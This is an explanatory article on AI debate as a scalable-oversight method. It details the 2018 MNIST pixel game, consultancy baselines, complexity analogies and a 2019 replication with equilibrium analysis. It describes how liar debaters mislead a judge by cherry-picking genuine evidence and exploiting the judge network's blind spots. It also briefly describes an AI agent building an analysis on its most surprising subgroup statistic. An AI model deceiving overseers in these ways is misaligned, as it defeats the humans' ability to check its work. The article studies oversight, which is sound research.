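# Testing AI debate on small games: hidden images, hidden text and whether honest arguers win

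## What AI debate is and why it is tested on small games

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence systems whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who picks a winner based on what the two have said and shown. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They tested it on a small game in which the whole dispute came down to a handful of pixels, and researchers have kept building small games of this kind since.

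Training an AI system to do what people want normally depends on somebody who can tell good work from bad. For a task like labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate the work and the system learns to imitate it. Nobody can demonstrate a robot's backflip, but anybody can recognise a successful one. Judging the work is harder when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, and an objection to the objection may be just as hard to assess. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science research project, computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and builds its analysis on the most surprising one. Nobody had told the agent not to do this, and even an expert would struggle to catch it from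 the finished work. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

### The game and its central claim

In its simplest form the debate game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
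5. One debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of listing everything relevant to Bali and Alaska, and a debater who switches to a new answer halfway, such as Hawaii, loses.

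The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. But if both debaters make their best move at every turn, the one branch they follow is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner at Go can compare two champions by letting them play and counting the score at the end. After training, the debaters can stop at step 2 and just answer, since the purpose of arguing was to shape their answers.

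Debate relies on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The five rules don't guarantee this. Whether it holds depends on the judge, the subject and the skill of the players, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question. A judge may keep believing a falsehood whatever the honest side shows, or may fail to follow the decisive step. A liar may also produce an argument too long for anyone to check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings.

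Even if the central claim is true, the proposal depends on three other things that Irving and colleagues hope are true. The first is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The second is that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will find such an equilibrium and stay there. The third is that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

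### The complexity analogy

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that reads its input and outputs yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. They then ask how much H can settle with different kinds of help. In the formulas, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

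| Who helps the judge | When the answer to q is yes | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| One adviser, who supplies x | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP |
| Two debaters, one turn each | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that the judge can answer quickly on its own. NP contains those where a yes answer has a proof that the judge can check quickly, even if the proof was hard to find. A completed sudoku is an example of such a proof. With a second debater, the judge can also handle Σ₂P, where a yes answer requires a proposal that holds up against every possible reply. The holiday question has this form, because the best destination is an x that no other destination y beats. PSPACE, at the bottom of the table, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount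 of memory, however long it runs. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The theorem behind the last row holds because any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a polynomial-length chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, followed by a quick check. If Alice chooses the values in the "there is" clauses and Bob chooses those in the "for every" clauses, the chain becomes a debate that Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes.

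Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The lower half contains four primes, so she says four and three, and Bob points to the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13. She must split again, and Bob again picks the half where her count is too high. After four such choices, Alice is claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that one number. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only n rounds, though counting its primes directly would be impractical for large n.

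Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP. If they are right, two opposing debaters can help a judge settle many more problems than one adviser can. But the analogy assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge, H, is slow but never wrong, has no prior beliefs, does not tire and cannot be charmed. Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption of unlimited debaters too strong, and later theorists have worked on protocols for debaters with limited computing power, though these cover fewer problems.

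*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of all-powerful debaters and asks how many bits the judge has to read. It proves that for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number need grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out the judge's entire calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge inspects that step. In theory, then, a judge can reach the right answer in a game that shows very little evidence, as long as the players choose perfectly what the judge looks at.

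### How a toy test works

To test debate, an experimenter must already know the right answer, which a real supervisor does not. The games therefore use labelled images, or questions with an agreed answer, so that the experimenter can count how often the correct answer wins.

In the original proposal, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer. In most tests, however, the experimenter assigns one player, the honest debater, to argue for the truth and the other, the liar, to argue for something false. The reasoning is that if the honest debater beats every possible liar, then a player free to choose its side would do best by being honest. A win over a clumsy liar is little evidence that the honest debater would beat every liar, so the players' skill matters as much as the score.

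Debate is meant for systems that think better than their judges, but few such systems existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters information that the judge couldn't see, so that they knew more than the judge even if they didn't think better. In their digit game, the debaters see a whole handwritten numeral while the judge sees up to six of its pixels. Debate raised accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9%. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale and each pixel as a stand-in for one point in a discussion.

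This substitution creates an information gap, in which the judge lacks facts that the debaters have. In a skill gap, the judge has the same facts but cannot reason from them as well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language models on both kinds of task and warned that, in the long run, superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic and much else besides access to hidden facts. Showing the judge the missing facts closes an information gap even without an argument, but a skill gap remains after the judge has seen everything, and only then does the judge have to rely on the debaters' reasoning. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 rerun of the digit game, points out that a judge with unlimited computing power and four visible patches of an image would not need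 arguments, because it could work them out for itself.

The evidence in these games has to be genuine, so a debater can choose which pixel to reveal but cannot change its colour. Without such evidence, the game does not work. Irving and colleagues note that two players cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin. In tests on written stories, verified quotations provide this evidence.

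A test of debate also has to limit how much evidence the judge sees. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about short stories that the judge could not read. The researchers note that an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as the debaters. They capped quotations so that a round could reveal on average at most 1.8% of the text, and they penalized the judge slightly for each extra round.

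A judge's score of 80% is hard to interpret without a floor, which is the score the judge would get without the debaters, and a ceiling, which is the score a fully informed judge would get. In the 2026 rerun, a judge that saw four random patches out of 36 named 60.6% of the digits correctly, and a classifier that saw the full images named 99.2%. For questions about a text, Kenton and colleagues use the score of a judge without the article as the floor and the score of a judge with the article as the ceiling.

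### Consultancy, the harder comparison

Where there is an information gap, it is not hard for debate to beat the floor, because an unaided judge has less to go on than the judge of a debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Giving the judge random evidence makes a somewhat better comparison, because the judge then sees as much as in a debate. If debate still wins, the opponent may have kept the liar in check, or debate may have won simply because someone who could see the picture chose the pixels.

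Consultancy separates the effect of an informed adviser from the effect of an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They doubled the consultant's allowance of text and quotations so that the judge received as much per round as from two debaters. In the complexity analogy, consultancy is the row with one adviser, and the case for debate depends on whether the rows below it do better.

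The comparison also matters in practice because consultancy resembles how people already train and use language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same structure in everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

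However, an experiment can make debate look better than it is if it compares debate only with forced consultancy, where the consultant is assigned an answer to argue for. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half of the time, as a deliberate worst case, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half the time. In their small experiment, with 100 questions and one judge model, consultancy rewarded truthfulness less than having the judge answer without help.

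Researchers have tried several fixes. Kenton and colleagues added a version in which the consultant picks its own side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge of a consultancy simply has no critic, and nobody has to argue for a falsehood. The consultant in the 2026 image game commits to whichever answer it can get the judge to score highest, true or false, which comes closer to what training would produce. But if honesty already earns that consultant its best score, an opponent has hardly any lying to prevent, so experimenters should check whether lying can raise the score before drawing strong conclusions from a tie between debate and consultancy.

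### Why small settings are still wanted

In 2018, researchers tested debate on pixels because language models could not yet hold a debate. Models now can, but researchers still use small games, partly because larger experiments take so much compute. Kenton and colleagues needed about five million model calls to cover nine tasks with 128 questions each. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds and conducts AI safety research, lists this problem among its research priorities. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2025, notes that oversight methods often need very large models to show any effect, and that positive results beyond a minimal two-turn exchange have been hard to obtain even with the most capable models. It therefore invites researchers to design settings where the supervised model is small but a protocol can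 still amplify a weak signal into supervision of a more capable system. This could let more groups run experiments, and run them faster.

Small trials can also expose faults early. UK AISI recommends them for experiments with human participants and cites studies at OpenAI in which malicious debaters won by using ambiguous language.

A harder problem is that the systems that most need this kind of supervision do not exist yet. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI warned that an oversight method may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, which would hide its failures. It suggested that one way around this is to set out a theoretical argument for why a method should keep working as systems improve, and then test the argument's assumptions on tasks within reach. The warning applies fully to a pixel game, since people can easily oversee it, so the game is useful for testing those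 assumptions.

In small games, unlike in language experiments, a computer can find the best possible move. The theory is about players who always make that move, and nobody knows how far a language model or a student debater falls short of that. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, 46% of the mistaken verdicts involved an honest debater who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Such losses may be due to the player rather than the rules. On a grid of 36 patches there are 58,905 ways to reveal four, and a computer can work through every line of play against a fixed judge, so if the honest side loses, it isn't because it overlooked a better move.

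## The 2018 digit game: revealing pixels to a judge that cannot see the image

The judge in Irving and colleagues' digit game is a small neural network. It sees only the four or six pixels that the debaters choose to reveal, then picks one of the two digits they have named. The main result, that the honest debater wins 88.9% of the time, depends on how the researchers trained the judge, how the debaters searched for good pixels and how the scoring treated a lie.

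### The judge

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, with light strokes on a black background. An average digit has about 150 nonzero pixels out of 784, according to *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013). These pixels contain parts of the stroke, and they are the only ones either debater may reveal.

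Irving and colleagues trained the judge before any debates. They showed it only six nonzero pixels from a training image, chosen at random, then compared its guess with the correct label and adjusted the network to make the right answer more likely. They chose new pixels each time an image was used again. They trained a second judge the same way with four pixels.

The network receives two grids the size of the image. One marks which pixels are visible, and the other gives their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. The network's design comes from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and only the input differs. The tutorial's code, *cnn_mnist.py*, defines a layer of 32 filters that each scan the image in 5 × 5 windows, then a layer of 64 such filters, with a step after each layer that halves the width and height. It then adds a layer of 1,024 units and switches off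 40% of them at random during training. The final layer outputs ten numbers called logits, one for each digit. The higher a digit's logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to that digit.

Irving and colleagues trained the judges with Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 128 images. They trained the six-pixel judge on 30,000 batches and the four-pixel judge on 50,000. Given random pixels from images not used in training, the judges identified the right digit 59.4% and 48.2% of the time, respectively, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. The judges stayed fixed after this training.

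### A 5 that the liar calls a 6

At the start of each game, the honest debater names the true digit and the liar names a different one. They then take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge has four or six, depending on the version of the game. The judge scores the final set of pixels, and the debater whose digit has the higher logit wins. The other eight logits don't count, even if one of them is the highest.

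In the example from Irving and colleagues' blog post, the image shows a 5. Alice, the liar, says it is a 6 and moves first. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, because a 6 has a curve there too. Bob, who is honest, answers with pixels from the top right corner, where a 5 has the end of its horizontal bar and most 6s have nothing. After three pixels each, the judge gives 5 the higher score and Bob wins.

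All of Alice's pixels are genuine, so her only way to deceive the judge is to reveal just the parts of the 5 that would also fit a 6. To rebut her, Bob only has to reveal pixels that don't easily fit a 6, and a 5 has several. Irving and colleagues expect that, in general, an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. If so, three pixels chosen well by the honest player and three chosen by the liar can help the judge more than six random ones.

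### How the debaters choose their pixels

Nobody trained the debaters. A program chooses each of their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far. The possible continuations form a tree. The current position is at the root, every available pixel is a branch, and each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. A single trip from the root to the end of a path, called a leaf, is a rollout. Before every move the program makes 10,000 of them:

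1. From the current position, it follows the branch that a selection rule ranks highest, then does the same for the opponent's reply, and continues until it reaches a leaf.
2. The judge scores the pixels at the leaf.
3. The program carries the result back up the path, adding one visit to each branch it used and updating that branch's average result. What is good for one debater is bad for the other, so the result changes sign at every turn.

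When the 10,000 rollouts are over, the debater reveals the pixel with the most visits.

The selection rule has to divide the rollouts between pixels that already look good and pixels that the search has hardly tried. Irving and colleagues give this formula for it:

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is the current position in the search, with the pixels revealed up to that point.
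- a is the pixel under consideration.
- N(s, a) is the number of earlier rollouts that chose a from position s.
- Σ N(s, b) is the same count added up over every available pixel b, so it is the total number of rollouts that have moved on from s.
- P is the weight that a pixel has before the search begins. A trained network could give promising pixels more weight, but there is none here, so every pixel gets 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels.
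- c, which the paper writes as c_puct, sets how strongly the search favours untried pixels. Its value is 1.

Suppose a digit has 150 nonzero pixels and the search has run 10,000 rollouts from the opening position. The square root of the number of rollouts is 100, so an untried pixel has a U of 100/150, or about 0.67. A pixel with 99 visits has a U of about 0.007, a hundredth as much.

Anyone who rebuilt the experiment from this formula alone would get debaters that play at random. With P the same for every pixel, U is always highest for the pixel with the fewest visits, so the search would spread its rollouts evenly and the visit counts would not show which pixel is best. The formula is half of a rule called PUCT, which also guides AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) gives the full rule, which chooses the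 pixel with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average result of the rollouts that went through a. Irving and colleagues say that they used the AlphaZero family's version of PUCT, and their debaters clearly did not play at random, so their program must have included Q. Anyone rebuilding the experiment also has to decide what Q should be for a pixel with no visits. Czech and colleagues treat such a pixel as a loss.

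### Results

Irving and colleagues played the game on the MNIST test set, with each side moving first in turn. They played it with and without precommitment, the rule that a debater must name its answer before anyone shows evidence and cannot change it afterwards.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
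| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In every row, the honest debater's win rate is above the judge's accuracy on random pixels. With precommitment, debate closes about three quarters of the gap between that accuracy and the roughly 99% a network can reach on whole images. Two extra pixels raise the judge's accuracy on random pixels by 11.2 percentage points, but raise the honest debater's win rate with precommitment by only 3.7.

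The weakest result is 51.0%, in the first row, where the honest debater moves first, can reveal only two pixels and faces a liar who can change its claim. Debate then adds less than three percentage points to the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

Moving second is an advantage for either side. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the honest debater has a winning plan for moving first. If it moves second, it can follow the same plan by acting at each turn as if the liar had not yet played its latest pixel. The judge ends up with the kind of pixel set the plan was designed to produce, and the order in which the pixels were revealed doesn't affect the judge's score. This can go wrong if the liar has already revealed the pixel the plan calls for. The same argument applies to the liar.

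How much the honest debater gains from moving second depends heavily on precommitment. The gain is about 3 points with precommitment, but without it the gain rises to 14.1 points with six pixels and 17.4 with four. This is probably because a liar who moves last and has not committed to a digit can wait to see which wrong digit the judge is closest to choosing, then use its final pixel to get the judge to choose it.

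### Precommitment and the nine lies

In the version without precommitment, the judge considers all ten logits, and the liar wins if the judge guesses any wrong digit. The liar may start by making a 4 look like a 9, then switch to an 8 if the honest debater's pixels rule out a 9. Precommitment prevents this switch, as in the holiday debate.

To score the version with precommitment, Irving and colleagues played nine separate games on each image, one for every wrong digit. If the liar won any of the nine, it won the image. This favors the liar, which gets credit for its best lie without having to identify it in advance. Even so, precommitment raised the honest debater's win rate by 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. In the four-pixel game, that gain is more than two thirds of debate's total improvement over random evidence.

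Precommitment changes what the honest debater has to prove. With it, each lie must be beatable by some way of playing, which can differ from lie to lie. Without it, a single way of playing must beat all nine lies. Any way of playing that does this also beats each lie separately, so with perfect play precommitment can never hurt the honest debater. It usually helps a lot, because the best pixels against a 6 may be useless against a 9, and two or three pixels seldom rule out every lie. Irving and colleagues see this as a small example of why short debates are powerful in theory, because fixing a claim in advance leaves fewer possible arguments to cover.

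The nine games also make the comparison with random evidence fairer than it might look. In each game the judge only has to choose between two digits, which is easier than picking one out of ten. But if the judge used the same random pixels in every game, the true digit would win all nine only when its logit was the highest of the ten. The honest win rate would then equal the judge's ordinary accuracy, which is 59.4% with six pixels. Debate adds a new set of pixels for each lie, which the debaters choose with that lie in mind.

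Playing nine games creates a problem of its own, because tree search is partly random and sometimes misses a good move. Suppose the honest debater ought to win all nine games on an image but slips in one game out of a hundred. It would then lose at least one of the nine on almost 9% of images, through bad luck alone. To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played each game three times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the program's random choices, and averaged the results for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest win rate falls from 88.9% to 87.7% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 83.8% with four. (The last figure happens to match the four-pixel rate in the table for an honest debater who moves first, which does include the averaging.)

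The game is small, but playing it takes a lot of computation. Each image requires 54 games, one for each combination of nine lies, three seeds and two playing orders. At six moves a game and 10,000 rollouts a move, the program makes more than three million rollouts for each handwritten digit.

### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

When the six-pixel judge sees random pixels, its mistakes show no obvious pattern. In debate, the liar's wins cluster on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

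The likely cause is the ban on revealing black pixels. An 8 has strokes at the top, middle and bottom and down both sides. Most of a 5 lies on or near the strokes of some plausible 8, so nearly every pixel that the honest debater can reveal also fits the lie. The two digits differ mainly in the empty space a 5 has where an 8 would close its loops, and the honest debater isn't allowed to show empty space. A 4 and a 9 differ in a similar way, since many 4s would become 9s if someone closed the gap at the top. The game in which Alice calls a 5 a 6 turns out differently because Bob can reveal a stroke in the 5 that most 6s lack.

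This also suggests that some lies should work in only one direction. It should be harder for a liar to pass off an 8 as a 5 than a 5 as an 8, because the honest debater can reveal the strokes that close the 8's loops.

In their paper, Irving and colleagues call the pattern "likely an artifact" of the nonzero-pixel rule, but in the blog post they say only that it may be one. They did not test this explanation by running the game with black pixels allowed, so it is plausible but unconfirmed. The change would have been fairly simple because the judge's two input grids can already distinguish a visible black pixel from a hidden one, though the judge would have needed retraining.

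If it is right, an honest debater can be correct, play perfectly and still lose, because the rules let it show what is present but not what is missing. Many real disputes are also about something missing, such as a control group that a study never had. A debate format that lets people quote a document but gives them no way to establish that it omits something would favour the liar in the same way.

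### How far the result reaches

Irving and colleagues concluded that honesty has an advantage in this game, since the honest debater wins more often than the judge is right on random pixels. They called the work "only a basic experiment", and their blog post described the results as "quite preliminary". They wanted later judges to be people, or models trained on human judgments, and later debaters to be powerful systems doing things that people cannot directly understand. They had also begun informal games in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog.

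On about 11% of the images, some lie beats the honest debater, so a debater who cared only about winning would do better to lie on those images, at least against an honest opponent. The experiment also never has two lying debaters face each other, so the 88.9% measures only how often an honest debater beats a lying one. It doesn't show how often two debaters would settle on the truth if both could choose what to claim.

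The ban on faked pixels narrows the test further, because neither debater can say anything false after the opening claim. The liar cherry-picks pixels, and the honest debater outweighs them with better evidence. This is worth testing, since people often mislead each other with true facts. But the game leaves out later false statements and the splitting of large claims that settled the prime-counting dispute, since a pixel has no smaller parts to argue about. With precommitment, who moves first hardly matters, which suggests that the back-and-forth adds little and that the game is close to one in which each side submits its three best pixels.

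*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the 2026 rerun, points out that the 2018 judge saw only the revealed pixels and never the debaters' claims. The experimenter used the claims only afterwards, to choose which two of the judge's ten logits to look up. The judge also couldn't take into account that the debaters had chosen the pixels. It was trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it treated three pixels crowded into one corner as if they had landed there by chance, while a person would wonder why a debater had chosen that corner.

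Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would require the correct labels for the images under debate, which a real supervisor would not have. The 2026 rerun argues for training the judge. The theory assumes a judge limited only in computing power, and a judge that does not account for its evidence coming from opponents has a further handicap. Training the judge therefore gives a better test of the theory, though a fixed judge is closer to the real supervisor's position. Even the fixed judge depended on labels, since it had learned what digits look like from thousands of correctly labelled images.

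A fixed network can also have blind spots, which are unusual sets of pixels that push its scores in a direction no person would find reasonable. Both debaters consult the judge throughout their search, so both can find and use these blind spots. Some of the liar's wins may come from blind spots and others from real ambiguity, as with a 5 that could pass for an 8, and a win rate cannot separate the two. The honest debater may also be winning some of its games through blind spots. Irving and colleagues say that debate does not try to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. But a debater's whole task in this game is to find inputs that move a network's scores, so adversarial examples are hard to keep out of the results.

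Random evidence is also an easy comparison to beat, for the same reasons that led later researchers to compare debate with consultancy. Irving and colleagues did not test a single adviser that chose all six pixels. The 2026 rerun was the first to make that comparison directly in this game.

The debaters are unrealistically well informed. They know the true digit, and they can test a pixel on the judge thousands of times before revealing it. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling the limit where debaters generalise perfectly from training to new cases. That is a sensible way to study the rules of the game, but it provides no evidence on whether trained debaters would be this skilled, or whether they would be honest.

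The debaters do not quite play perfectly either. With 150 nonzero pixels there are about 14 billion possible sets of six, so the 10,000 rollouts before the opening move can cover fewer than one in a million of them. By the last move only 145 pixels are left, and the search can try them all. Both the liar and the honest debater therefore search least thoroughly when choosing the early moves, which shape the rest of the game. Irving and colleagues reported results for only one search budget, so it is unclear whether the liar would win more or less often if both debaters searched ten times as much.

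## The 2019 replication: stronger players, clothing images and learning from verdicts

In 2019, Vojta Kovařík, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal rebuilt the digit game as a project of the third AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams research AI safety. Irving advised them. They varied the players' search budget from zero to ten times the original and tried the game on pictures of clothing. They also used the verdicts to train a classifier that takes whole images as input.

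### Deeper search and the last move

The team kept the 2018 rules and measured the honest win rate with and without precommitment, in debates of 4, 6 and 10 pixels. Their players used the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, which has a different selection formula from PUCT. Their results for the original game were close to those of 2018.

The honest debater won more often when the players revealed more pixels and when they searched with more rollouts. Players with zero rollouts choose pixels at random, so without precommitment their honest win rate is the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Any rise above that rate comes from the players' skill.

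Search takes a lot of computation, so the team tested the strongest players on very few images. The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error for a win rate near 80%.

| Rollouts per move | Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | ±1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±7.8 points |

The honest win rate dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and the team suggested that the small samples might be the reason. That is plausible with margins this wide, but it also means we can't tell from this experiment whether searching beyond the 2018 budget helps the honest debater or the liar.

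The effect of moving second was still large enough to detect. When the players search only a little, the second player has a very large advantage, whether it is honest or lying. Most of this advantage disappears once the players search enough. The team concluded that being able to react to the opponent does not decide these games. They conjectured that the second player benefits mainly because it moves last, and tree search is better at looking one move ahead than several.

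In a six-pixel debate on a typical digit, the player with the last move has about 145 pixels to choose from, and 1,000 rollouts are enough to try each of them about seven times. The player with the move before has 146 pixels and 145 possible replies to each, which makes more than 21,000 combinations. A thousand rollouts cover less than 5% of these, so this player is mostly guessing about the reply, while its opponent can find the best one.

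Later experiments with perfect players give the conjecture some indirect support. *My personal research agenda*, a 2026 forerunner of the rerun with image patches, compared two ways of revealing four patches of a digit. In one, the first debater shows two patches and then its opponent shows two. In the other, they alternate one at a time. The first debater's best answer was the true digit on 94.84% of images in the first arrangement and 94.98% in the second. The difference was small even though the first arrangement should help the opponent, who sees all of the first debater's evidence before choosing any of its own. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also found a small difference, 95.25% against 95.30%.

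Moving second may still give some advantage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proves that in a general version of this game, the second player never does worse than the first if both play perfectly, though the two may do equally well. Irving and colleagues still measured a gap of 14.1 points in the six-pixel game without precommitment, using 10,000 rollouts and a hundred times as many images. In that version, either a deeper search is needed to remove the advantage or some of it always remains.

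### Clothing

Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, made as a harder replacement for the handwritten digits. It has the same image size and number of classes, so the team could reuse the game unchanged. The honest debater won less often on clothing than on digits in every version they tried.

They believed this was mostly because a picture of a coat has many more nonblack pixels than a picture of a 7, which gives the players roughly ten times as many choices per move. That estimate must be too high, because an average digit has about 150 nonblack pixels and the whole image has only 784, so the number can grow about fivefold at most. But even a smaller increase matters, because the choices multiply from move to move. If each player had only twice as many pixels to choose from, there would be 64 times as many ways to play a six-pixel debate, and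 10,000 rollouts would cover far less of the game.

A larger game makes the search worse for both players, though. It lowers the honest debater's win rate only if the honest debater needs the search more than the liar does. The digit results suggest that this is the case, since the honest debater won more often when both players searched more.

The 2026 rerun allows a rough check of whether the number of moves fully explains why clothing is harder than digits. It divides both kinds of picture into 36 patches and computes perfect play, so if the number of moves were the whole explanation, clothing should be as easy as digits. With four alternating turns and a fixed judge, the first debater's answer was true for 95.3% of digits but only 79.6% of clothing. Even a classifier that sees the full pictures does worse on clothing, getting 90.5% right compared with 99.2% for digits. But debate falls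 10.9 points short of the classifier on clothing and only 3.9 points short on digits.

Shown four random patches, the judge does better on clothing (66.7%) than on digits (60.6%), so a weak judge doesn't easily explain why clothing is harder in debate either. A likelier cause is that some classes, such as shirts, pullovers and coats, have similar outlines. A liar can therefore find several genuine patches of a shirt that would look just as natural on a coat. The extra moves probably hurt the 2019 players, but stronger search would not have made clothing as easy as digits.

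### Why a high win rate is not enough

The team wanted to measure which answers debaters would pick if they were free to choose, because the honest win rate doesn't show this.

An obvious measure is the chance that the true answer beats a randomly chosen false one, which the team calls the truth-win probability. The team explains that this measure can mislead, because one false answer may do better than the true one even when the probability is 99.9%, and every false answer may do worse even when it is only 51%.

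Their alternative starts with a table that has a row and a column for every possible answer. Each cell contains the average result of a debate between two answers, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Skilled debaters can predict these results before anyone reveals a pixel, so choosing an answer is itself a game in which both players pick at the same time and the table gives the payoff. Debate promotes truth on a question if the only Nash equilibrium of this game is for both players to pick the true answer.

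Suppose that an image shows a 4 and that the only permitted answers are 4, 9 and 1. The win rates below are invented.

| Answer | Against 4 | Against 9 | Against 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | – | 45% | 95% | 70% |
| 9 | 55% | – | 60% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% | – | 22.5% |

The true answer, 4, has the best record by a wide margin. But if both debaters answer 4, each wins half of the time, and either could raise its chances to 55% by switching to 9. If both answer 9, neither gains by switching, since 4 would win only 45% of the time and 1 only 40%. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to answer 9. The true answer's strong record against 1 doesn't help it, because no sensible debater would answer 1.

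Sometimes no single answer is stable. If 1 beat 9 in 60% of their debates instead of losing 60%, then 9 would usually beat 4, 4 would usually beat 1, and 1 would usually beat 9, as in rock, paper, scissors. The debaters would have to randomise, and in equilibrium they would answer 9 three quarters of the time, 4 one sixth of the time and 1 one twelfth of the time. They would now sometimes choose the true answer, 4, even though its own results would be the same as before, with an average of 70%.

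To cover such cases, the team defined the truth-promotion likelihood as the probability that a debater gives the true answer if it picks one of the game's equilibria at random and plays it. This likelihood is 0 in the first example and 1/6 in the second. It would be 1 if the truth beat each rival 51% of the time. The team conjectured that most reasonable uses of debate will succeed if and only if this likelihood is high. The 51% case gives some reason to doubt this, because a system that learns from a limited number of noisy verdicts might never detect so small an advantage.

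For truth to be the only equilibrium, it has to beat every lie. The team also remarked that truth could be the only equilibrium while tying with some of the lies, but this is mistaken. If the truth ties with one lie and beats all the others, a debater who usually tells the truth and very occasionally tells that lie still can't lose on average, so there is more than one equilibrium.

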